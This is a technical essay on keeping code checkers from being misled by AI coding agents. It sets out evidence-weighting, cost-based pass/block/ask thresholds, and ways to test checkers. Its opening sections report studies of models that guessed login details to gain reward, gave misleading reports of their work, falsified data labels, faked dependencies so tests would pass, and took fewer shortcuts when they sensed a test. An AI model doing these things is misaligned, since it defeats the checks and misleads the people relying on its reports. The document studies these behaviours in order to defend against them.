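It is hard to establish why an agent's work misleads a checker. Accidents are probably the most common cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mostly to eagerness to finish the task and an overly permissive reading of the user's instructions. There seems to be no good count of how often a name, comment or import in agents' everyday code leads checkers to trust the code when they shouldn't. Such a count would need a reliable record of what each user wanted, which is usually missing.

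The evidence for habits learned in training is more direct. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks rewarded models for guessing login details they had not been given. The behaviour also appeared in new tasks without that flaw. A wider audit found that around half of the computer-use training environments either rewarded unwanted shortcuts or allowed them, and Anthropic removed those environments from future training runs. In separate tests on unfamiliar computer tasks, the model took such shortcuts about 15% of the time. In a later statement on cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

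Models in training also reason about how a grader will judge their work. Mythos 5.1 did this in most long coding episodes at the start of its reinforcement learning, even when the prompt didn't mention a grader. Anthropic thinks most of these cases did not involve gaming the grader. Thinking about a grader may just lead a model to test its code more carefully.

These results show that training can reward the wrong behaviour and that the behaviour can spread to new tasks. They don't show that any model has learned to write reassuring names or docstrings because a checker relies on them. To test that, researchers could train two copies of a model, reward only one for passing a checker that reads these signals, and count how often each copy gives faulty code reassuring names or docstrings.

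Deliberate deception is the hardest to establish, because a false statement may be a mistake. The closest evidence comes from agents' reports on their own work. Anthropic looked for clear contradictions between what a model did in training and what it then reported. On a shared set of tasks, it found them in 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes and 0.59% of Claude Opus 4.6's. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra in coding tasks chosen to provoke them.

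OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools, and had a monitor classify each model's response. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) as something a reasonable user would strongly object to. It gave less serious flags, which include overstated success, to 13.62% of Astra's responses and 19.46% of Sol's. It found no response from either model that was part of a wider misaligned plan. Anthropic likewise found no long-term strategic deception when it monitored Fable 5.1 in internal use.

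Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

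In a small experiment reported in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude models on a task with a planted shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 may have changed its behaviour because it expected scrutiny, or because the added sentence made clear that the shortcut was unwelcome.

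On a broader set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Some of Fable 5.2's reports gave different numbers from its code, in ways that changed what the solution did. At first these reports made peralice suspect that the graders had marked honest runs as cheating. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour changed, or in which direction, when the model thought it was being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, a judge model linked internal signs of this belief to a concrete choice the model made. Until someone measures the effect, low rates of deception in tests can't show how often a checker will encounter deception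 in ordinary use.

### Giving weight to signals by who controls them

A checker can choose its evidence well without knowing an agent's motives, by giving more weight to signals that are hard for the agent to produce when the work is faulty.

| Signal | Who controls it | Cost to the agent of having it on faulty work | Cost to the checker of obtaining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and comments | The agent | Almost none | Almost none, since a parser can read them |
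| Imports the code needs to run | The agent, within the limits of what runs | Low if a substitute will do, higher if the real library must do the work | Moderate, since the checker has to install the real library and run the code |
| Calls written by others | The people who wrote them | High, since the agent would have to edit their files, which the change would show | Moderate, since the checker has to search the project and its history |
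| The user's request | The user | High if the checker reads the original | Often the highest, since someone has to write it, keep it and link it to the change |

The user's original request deserves the most weight as independent evidence, followed by calls that other people wrote, then imports the code actually uses, and finally names and comments. A docstring is still the quickest way to find out what a function is supposed to do, and a checker can treat it as a claim to test.

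If the docstring of `month_fraction` promises 30/360, the checker can run an existing caller with the dates for the whole of January and require a result of exactly 1. The faulty version fails, and the agent would have to repair the day count to pass while keeping the docstring. The test therefore makes the docstring harder to keep for faulty code than for correct code, as Spence's condition requires. Exempting the function because of its docstring removes that difference.

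An unused import is as easy to add as a comment, and even an import that the code needs can mislead. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to get software projects running and sometimes replaced a missing library with one they had made up. The tests passed only because of the replacement. Telling the agents not to do this reduced the problem but didn't end it. A checker should therefore install libraries from their usual source, in a copy of the project without the agent's substitutes.

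Other people's calls to a function are good evidence because those people had their own reasons for writing them. If a colleague's rent calculation already passes calendar days to `month_fraction`, an agent can't change that by rewriting the docstring. But a new function has no such callers, and if the agent writes them too, it may repeat its own misunderstanding in them. The project's history shows who wrote each call, though an agent using a developer's account may appear under the developer's name.

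*Truthgate* (2026) points out that benchmarks like SWE-bench run their tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, which the agent controls. A test is much better evidence if a person wrote it before the task began and the checker keeps it where the agent can't edit it than if the agent wrote it alongside its code.

The checker should read the user's request in the original ticket or message, because the agent wrote its summary of the request just as it wrote the code comments. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 overstated what a user had authorised in rare cases, and even an honest summary can leave out the detail that the code gets wrong. If the original request is only a sentence or two, asking the user for the missing rule may take less time than gathering weaker evidence from the code.

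## Choosing to pass, block or ask, and testing the checker

A checker rarely knows the intended specification for certain, but it still has to pass each change, block it or ask someone. A rough probability that the code is wrong is enough to choose among these, provided the team has some idea how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that an artifact violates the intended specification. Passing it is a mistake with probability *p*, and blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected costs are

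passing: *p* × (cost of a false pass)

blocking: (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false block)

Suppose a false pass does 50 units of harm and a false block does 5, where a unit is equivalent to a few minutes of a developer's time. If *p* is the probability of a real violation, blocking does less harm on average when 5(1 − *p*) < 50*p*, or when *p* is above 5/55, about 9%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. It is 50% for a style slip, where either mistake does 5 units of harm, and about 1% for a payment error, where a false pass does 500 and a false block still does 5. A checker that uses one threshold for every rule will be too strict about style or too lax about payments.

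Now suppose the checker can also ask a question that settles the matter, with a loss of 1. Passing has a lower expected loss than asking when 50*p* < 1, which means *p* is below 2%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than asking when 5(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* is above 80%. Between 2% and 80%, the checker should ask. For example, if it estimates a 30% chance that `month_fraction` was meant for calendar months, it should ask, but without that option it should block.

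Questions are most valuable near 9%, where the better of the two guesses has an expected loss of about 4.5 and asking reduces it by 3.5. At 50%, where the checker is least sure, blocking has an expected loss of only 2.5 and asking reduces it by 1.5. A team that can answer ten questions a day should therefore start with those near 9%. If asking carries a loss of more than about 4.5, perhaps because the only person who knows the answer is on leave, it is never worthwhile.

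### When the probability or the answer is wrong

These thresholds assume that the checker is *calibrated*, so that about 10% of the artifacts it rates at 10% are faulty. If it reports 1% for a group in which 5% are faulty, it passes them all at an average cost of 2.5 each, when asking would have cost 1. Overconfidence that an artifact is faulty does less damage. If the checker reports 90% when the true figure is 60%, it blocks at an average cost of 2 each.

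The low probabilities therefore matter most and are also the hardest to confirm. If a person reviews 150 artifacts that the checker rated below 2% and finds no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 2%.

A checker that is calibrated on one set of programs can be miscalibrated on another, because base rates differ. Evidence that justifies 90% confidence in a fault on a benchmark where half the programs are faulty justifies only about 32% in a project where 5% of submissions are faulty. At 32%, the checker should ask rather than block. Lahiri lists suggestions with calibrated confidence among the largely unexplored problems in this field, so for now a team has to measure calibration on its own code.

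People also give wrong answers. If the person is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, and the checker does what the person says, asking costs

1 + 0.1 × 50*p* + 0.1 × 5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 + 4.5*p*

The range in which asking pays then shrinks from both ends, but mostly from the top.

| Wrong answers | Pass below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 80% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 37% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 21% |
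| 30% | 6.8% | 14% |

Once about 39% of answers are wrong, there is no range of fault probabilities in which asking is worthwhile. The upper limit of that range falls so quickly because wrongly approving a faulty artifact carries a penalty of 50. For example, if an artifact has a 50% chance of being faulty and the person is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a violation after an approval is still 10%, which is above the 9% threshold for blocking. Asking is pointless in this case because the checker should block whatever the person says.

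### Asking about a concrete input

"Is `month_fraction` correct?" is a poor question, because the person has to work out which specification the checker has in mind. It is better to show the inferred specification beside the verdict, with the evidence for it and an input on which the likely readings differ:

```text
Verdict:         unsure
Inferred rule:   returns the fraction of a calendar month
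Evidence:        the function's name; two callers in rent/
Test input:      all of February 2027, days = 28
Result:          0.933 (this rule requires 1)
Other reading:   30/360, where the caller should pass 30
```

The choice of input matters because April has 30 days under both readings, so a landlord and a bond trader would give the same answer for an example covering the whole month. The person also needs a way to say that the input can't occur, since a team that uses 30/360 correctly would never pass 28 for the whole of February.

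TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri helped develop, chooses its questions in this way. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests for a request. The system prioritizes tests on which the candidates disagree, and the user marks each one "Yes", "No" or "Undef" (undefined). TiCoder then runs the candidates and discards those that conflict with the answers.

For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", in one proposed test [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers "No" rules out every candidate that keeps duplicates. Another test, in which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3], can't separate those candidates from the rest because neither list repeats a number.

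In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. Their cognitive load fell significantly with the tool, and most preferred using it. The tests they approved also remained useful as regression tests, which catch later changes that break the same behaviour.

The gain is large for so few questions, but the study was small and used benchmark problems rather than the developers' own projects. It also doesn't report the rate of wrong answers needed for the table above. The method can't catch a misreading that every candidate shares, because the system only asks about differences between candidates. Lahiri adds that generating enough candidates becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

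### Completing a program to expose an assumption

A checker can ask about an assumption only after someone notices that the checker made it. In *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, Liu, Li and colleagues describe a method for making assumptions explicit. They work at the National University of Singapore, Nanjing University and the CISPA research centre in Germany.

A model that reports a bug has usually seen only a fragment of the program. Liu and colleagues define a *completion* as the unchanged fragment plus whatever code and surroundings are missing. Many completions fit any fragment, so a claim about the fragment is true or false only relative to M, the set of completions that one is prepared to accept:

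a bug report holds if at least one completion in M has the bug

a claim of safety holds if every completion in M is free of it

An AI-written report about cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, said that copying a string into a 40-byte buffer could overflow it, although the code checks the length first. The overflow can happen if the function that supplies the string returns 40 characters with no end marker and gives their length as 20. Such a function would compile but break the normal conventions for strings in C. The variable names `randstr` and `randlen` also suggest that `randlen` holds the length of `randstr`. The report is therefore right if M contains every program that compiles, but wrong if M contains only programs that follow these conventions.

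The team's tool, WitGen, has a coding agent write a small completion in which the reported bug should occur. It compiles and runs the result, and a separate detector checks whether the bug really happens. The agent has up to three attempts. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

| Claims | Number | Bug shown | Bug shown only under unrealistic assumptions | Bug not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real security flaws | 50 | 43 | 0 | 7 |
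| False bug reports to cURL | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| True claims about contest-style programs | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| False claims about contest-style programs | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

A crash alone doesn't justify a block. For 11 of the 27 false claims, the agent triggered the bug by assuming something unrealistic. The researchers could recognise these cases because they had the cURL developers' replies and the original test conditions, which a checker normally wouldn't have. A failed attempt to reproduce a bug doesn't clear the code either, since the agent couldn't reproduce 7 of the 50 real flaws.

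The completion is still useful because it turns a vague warning into a specific question. One cURL function stores a character and moves to the next position without checking for space. The agent's completion reserved a single byte and called the function twice. cURL's developers had rejected this report because callers are supposed to make sure there is room. A checker could search for a caller that fails to do this, and ask a maintainer only if the search is inconclusive.

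When the researchers added the missing assumptions to the prompts, the agent no longer produced a bug for any of the 27 false claims. This supports their explanation of the errors. But they chose the assumptions knowing that the claims were false, so the experiment doesn't show that a checker could find the missing assumptions by itself.

The same method would help with a report that `month_fraction` undercharges tenants in February. A completion can produce the undercharge only if it includes a caller that passes 28 for the whole month. If every real caller counts days by the 30/360 rule, the checker can drop the report.

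### When to demand a written specification

If the same question keeps coming up, someone should write the answer down as a rule. If writing the rule takes as much effort as answering 20 questions, it saves effort after the twentieth. A written rule is also safer when mistakes are very serious. If a false pass is 5,000 times as bad as a question, the checker may pass code without asking only if *p* is below 0.02%, and inference from names and imports can't justify that much confidence. Someone should also write the rule down when an agent wrote a new function along with its callers and documentation, because the checker then has no independent evidence to infer from.

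A useful specification can be short. *Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tested 267 words of rules for financial and healthcare software. The rules require exact decimal arithmetic for money and a stated zone for times, and they require a repeated payment request to take effect only once. Five models wrote code for each of 50 tasks both with and without the rules, which the tasks themselves did not mention. In 95 of the 100 cases where the number of defects differed, the version with the rules had fewer. An independent security scanner found 11 issues of medium or high severity in the code written with the rules and 53 in the code written without them.

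Dhuri registered the hypotheses and the analysis before generating any code, which makes selective reporting less likely. But the nine main checks test for the kinds of defect the rules forbid, and Dhuri wrote both the rules and the tasks. The security scanner's results are better evidence because the scanner was developed independently. The rules also can't replace a specification of the task, since they cover how to represent a refund but not who is entitled to one.

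Written rules matter most where a project departs from common practice. For the SWE-CC benchmark in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) collected the contribution rules of 12 Python projects and turned 823 of them into automatic checks. Only 12 of the 823 rules resemble a rule in another project, and some of the 823 contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message (the note that describes a change), while Flask forbids one.

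Four models carried out 500 tasks with each of two agent programs, first with a link to the project's documentation and then with the rules in a local file. With the simpler program, compliance with commit conventions rose from 60% to 87% when the rules were in the file. Compliance with language and framework style rose only from 84% to 85%, probably because the models already knew the usual style. With only a link, the agents were instructed to read the documentation, but they tried to in only 29% of runs and obtained any of the rules in 13%.

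### Extracting a specification from a description

Some of the work of writing a specification can be automated if a description already exists. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) presents a tool that turns a description into a formal specification. A language model first writes the top-level condition, leaving its parts as plain sentences, and then formalises each part in turn. After every step, an automatic solver checks whether the unfinished specification can still agree with the user's examples.

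One task is to decide where to place a bomb on a grid so that it destroys all the walls. Suppose the model formalises "valid position" with rows numbered from 0. The user's example puts a bomb at (1, 1) on a one-cell grid, which this definition excludes, so the solver can reject the definition before the model has formalised what the bomb does.

Lee and Heo tested the specifications on programming exercises and on 501 Java methods linked to real bugs. For the exercises, a specification counted as right if it accepted every correct output and rejected more than half of the wrong ones. With GPT-4.1-mini, the tool got 103 of 164 basic exercises and 59 of 127 harder ones right. An earlier tool's best scores were 86 and 24.

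It did much worse on the Java methods:

| Result on the 501 methods | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the correct behaviour tested and catches the bug | 42 | 8% |
| Accepts the correct behaviour tested but misses the bug | 401 | 80% |
| Catches the bug but rejects some correct behaviour | 24 | 5% |
| Does neither | 34 | 7% |

A checker that relied on these specifications would make few false blocks but many false passes, because four-fifths of the specifications were too weak to catch the bug. This is still progress, since the earlier tool found only 6 or 14 usable specifications, depending on its settings. The model was small even for 2026, and its input included each method's source code as well as its documentation comment, so the test doesn't isolate the comment's contribution.

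A specification can look right and still contain a misreading. Lee and Heo give an example for a method that counts the ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Its documentation says that 66 is the largest *n* for which every answer fits in a 64-bit integer. The extracted specification requires an error for every *n* above 66, but the method correctly returns 67 for *n* = 67 and *k* = 1, because there are 67 ways to choose one item from 67. A developer who read only the formula might well approve it, but seeing this input would make the mistake obvious.

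Examples also help the tool during extraction. It got 59 of the harder exercises right when given three correct input-output pairs for each, and 40 when given none. Asking the person who wrote the request for three examples is reasonable.

### Testing the checker

A team can't choose sensible thresholds until it knows how often its checker is wrong. The best test cases to start with are the project's own bug fixes, because each one provides a faulty and a corrected version of the same code. The checker should block the faulty version and pass the corrected one. The team should count a pair as correct only if the checker gets both versions right, because otherwise a checker that passes everything would score 50%.

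*ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used matched pairs to test a checker for robot software. The checker predicts whether two modules will work together by comparing their declared properties, such as their coordinate systems and the motors they control. It caught 10 of 16 documented bugs and accepted all 16 corrected versions, which the researchers made by removing the mismatch from each case.

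Those 16 acceptances are weak evidence. The researchers made each twin by changing the field that the checker compares, so no mismatch remained for it to flag. For the six bugs it had missed, accepting the twin shows nothing. A better test used the developers' real fixes for six bugs, and the checker accepted five. It rejected the sixth because the corrected module still used a function with the same name, and the checker couldn't detect that the developers had rewritten the code to suit the function's new form. With only six cases, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%.

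Qin and colleagues took two precautions worth copying. They froze the checker's code before preparing the test cases, so they couldn't adjust it to fit those cases. They also had an AI agent reconstruct the successful cases from public sources without knowing about the bugs. The reconstruction exposed errors in their own preparation and lowered the detection rate on these bugs from 71% to 62%.

The next step is to rename the code in each pair twice, once with neutral names and once with misleading ones, without changing what it does. Verdicts should stay the same, except under rules about the names themselves. Misleading names caused both false blocks and false passes in experiments by Shen, Xi and colleagues, so the team should record which way each verdict changed.

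Seeded faults, which the team inserts on purpose, add cases that past fixes don't cover. They should include more than altered numbers and comparisons. In the bond project, someone might replace 30/360 with Actual/360 in one caller, or have a caller pass elapsed days to `month_fraction`. Someone who knows the intended behaviour should confirm that each change breaks it. The team should interpret detection rates for seeded faults cautiously, because they can be high even for checkers that miss many natural bugs.

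None of these tests uses the checker's everyday work, so people also need to review a random sample of that work, including passes. Developers complain about false blocks, but false passes go unnoticed until they cause trouble. If the checker passes 800 changes in a month and reviewers find 2 violations in a random sample of 100 of them, the best estimate is 16 violations among the 800, with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 56. Reviewers should judge each change against the original request before seeing the checker's verdict.

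### Counting the rules that did not apply

A team can't use a rule to judge a change that the rule doesn't cover. Each check in SWE-CC therefore first selects the items its rule covers, such as every commit the agent made, and then tests each one. If it finds none, Dang and colleagues record the rule as inapplicable rather than passed. If the rule applies but the evidence is missing, for instance because a file can't be parsed, they record the verdict as withheld.

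These categories make a large difference. In 8,000 runs, 304 of the 823 rules never applied. In a typical run, about a quarter of a project's rules applied, and the agents complied with 57% of those. If Dang and colleagues had counted inapplicable rules as passes, compliance would have appeared to be roughly 90%. Withheld verdicts were also common for some kinds of rules. The checks could judge only about 27% of the applicable rules on general code quality, mostly because the rest required running tools in the full project.

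Even a correct compliance rate can mislead if nobody looks at how many rules applied. Dang and colleagues give the example of a one-line commit with no description, which triggers 6 rules and satisfies all of them. A submission with a full description and release notes triggers 24 and satisfies 23. The second scores lower, 96% against 100%, although its author did more of what the project wants.

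Every check should have at least three small test cases, one that satisfies the rule, one that breaks it and one to which it doesn't apply. In SWE-CC, 93% of the checks have all three. Django's rule that commit messages use the past tense shows why the cases should come from the written rule. Most projects use the imperative, so a check written from habit would fail messages that follow Django's rule and pass imperative ones that break it. The actual check looks for verbs that end in "-ed" or appear on a list of 118 irregular forms, and its verdicts matched a human reader's on 3,647 of 3,661 commits.

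The test cases don't remove the need for human review. Claude Opus 5 wrote the SWE-CC checks, and two engineers independently examined 150 of them. They agreed on 94% of their verdicts and, after adjustment for project size, accepted an estimated 87% of the checks. Most of the disputed checks covered things that the rule didn't, which leads to false reports of violations. Dang and colleagues left the rejected checks in the benchmark, so perhaps one in eight of its checks is faulty.

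### Reading a table of results

Suppose the bond project's checker enforces the rule that code must follow the day-count convention its data requires. The team tests the checker on 40 past fixes and 100 seeded faults, and the rule applies to every item. All the numbers are invented.

| Material | Items | Passed | Blocked | Asked | "Rule did not apply" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty versions | 40 | 4 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
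| Corrected versions | 40 | 29 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Faulty versions, misleading names | 40 | 11 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Corrected versions, misleading names | 40 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Seeded faults | 100 | 6 | 80 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

The false-pass rate in the first row is 9 in 40, or 22.5%. The checker passed four faulty versions and marked the rule as not applicable to another five, which would reach the product just as easily. Leaving out those five would give a rate of only 10%. The checker let through 9 in 100 seeded faults, so the seeded faults are probably easier to find than the project's natural ones.

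The costs from the decision rule turn these counts into something a team can act on. Take 1,000 submissions, 50 of them faulty, and assume that a person settles every case in which the checker asks or gives no verdict:

faulty work: 50 × (9/40 × 50 + 9/40 × 1) ≈ 574

correct work: 950 × (2/40 × 5 + 4/40 × 1) ≈ 333

The checker's total cost is about 906. That is far less than the 2,500 cost of passing everything, but only slightly less than the 1,000 cost of asking a person about every submission. With misleading names, the checker's total rises to about 2,150, so the team would do better to ask about everything, if its people could keep answering that many questions carefully.

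The table also shows that the checker's skips should be fixed first. If the checker applied its rule to the five faulty versions it skipped, and blocked them, the cost would fall by about 310. Eliminating every false block would reduce it by only about 240, although the developers would probably notice that improvement sooner.

The team can check these estimates against the sampled passes. With the original names, the checker would pass about 819 of the 1,000 submissions, and about 11 of those, or 1.4%, would be faulty. Finding 2 violations in a sample of 100 would be consistent with that, but finding 10 would mean that the project receives more faulty work than the team assumed, or that its past fixes are easier to judge than current submissions.
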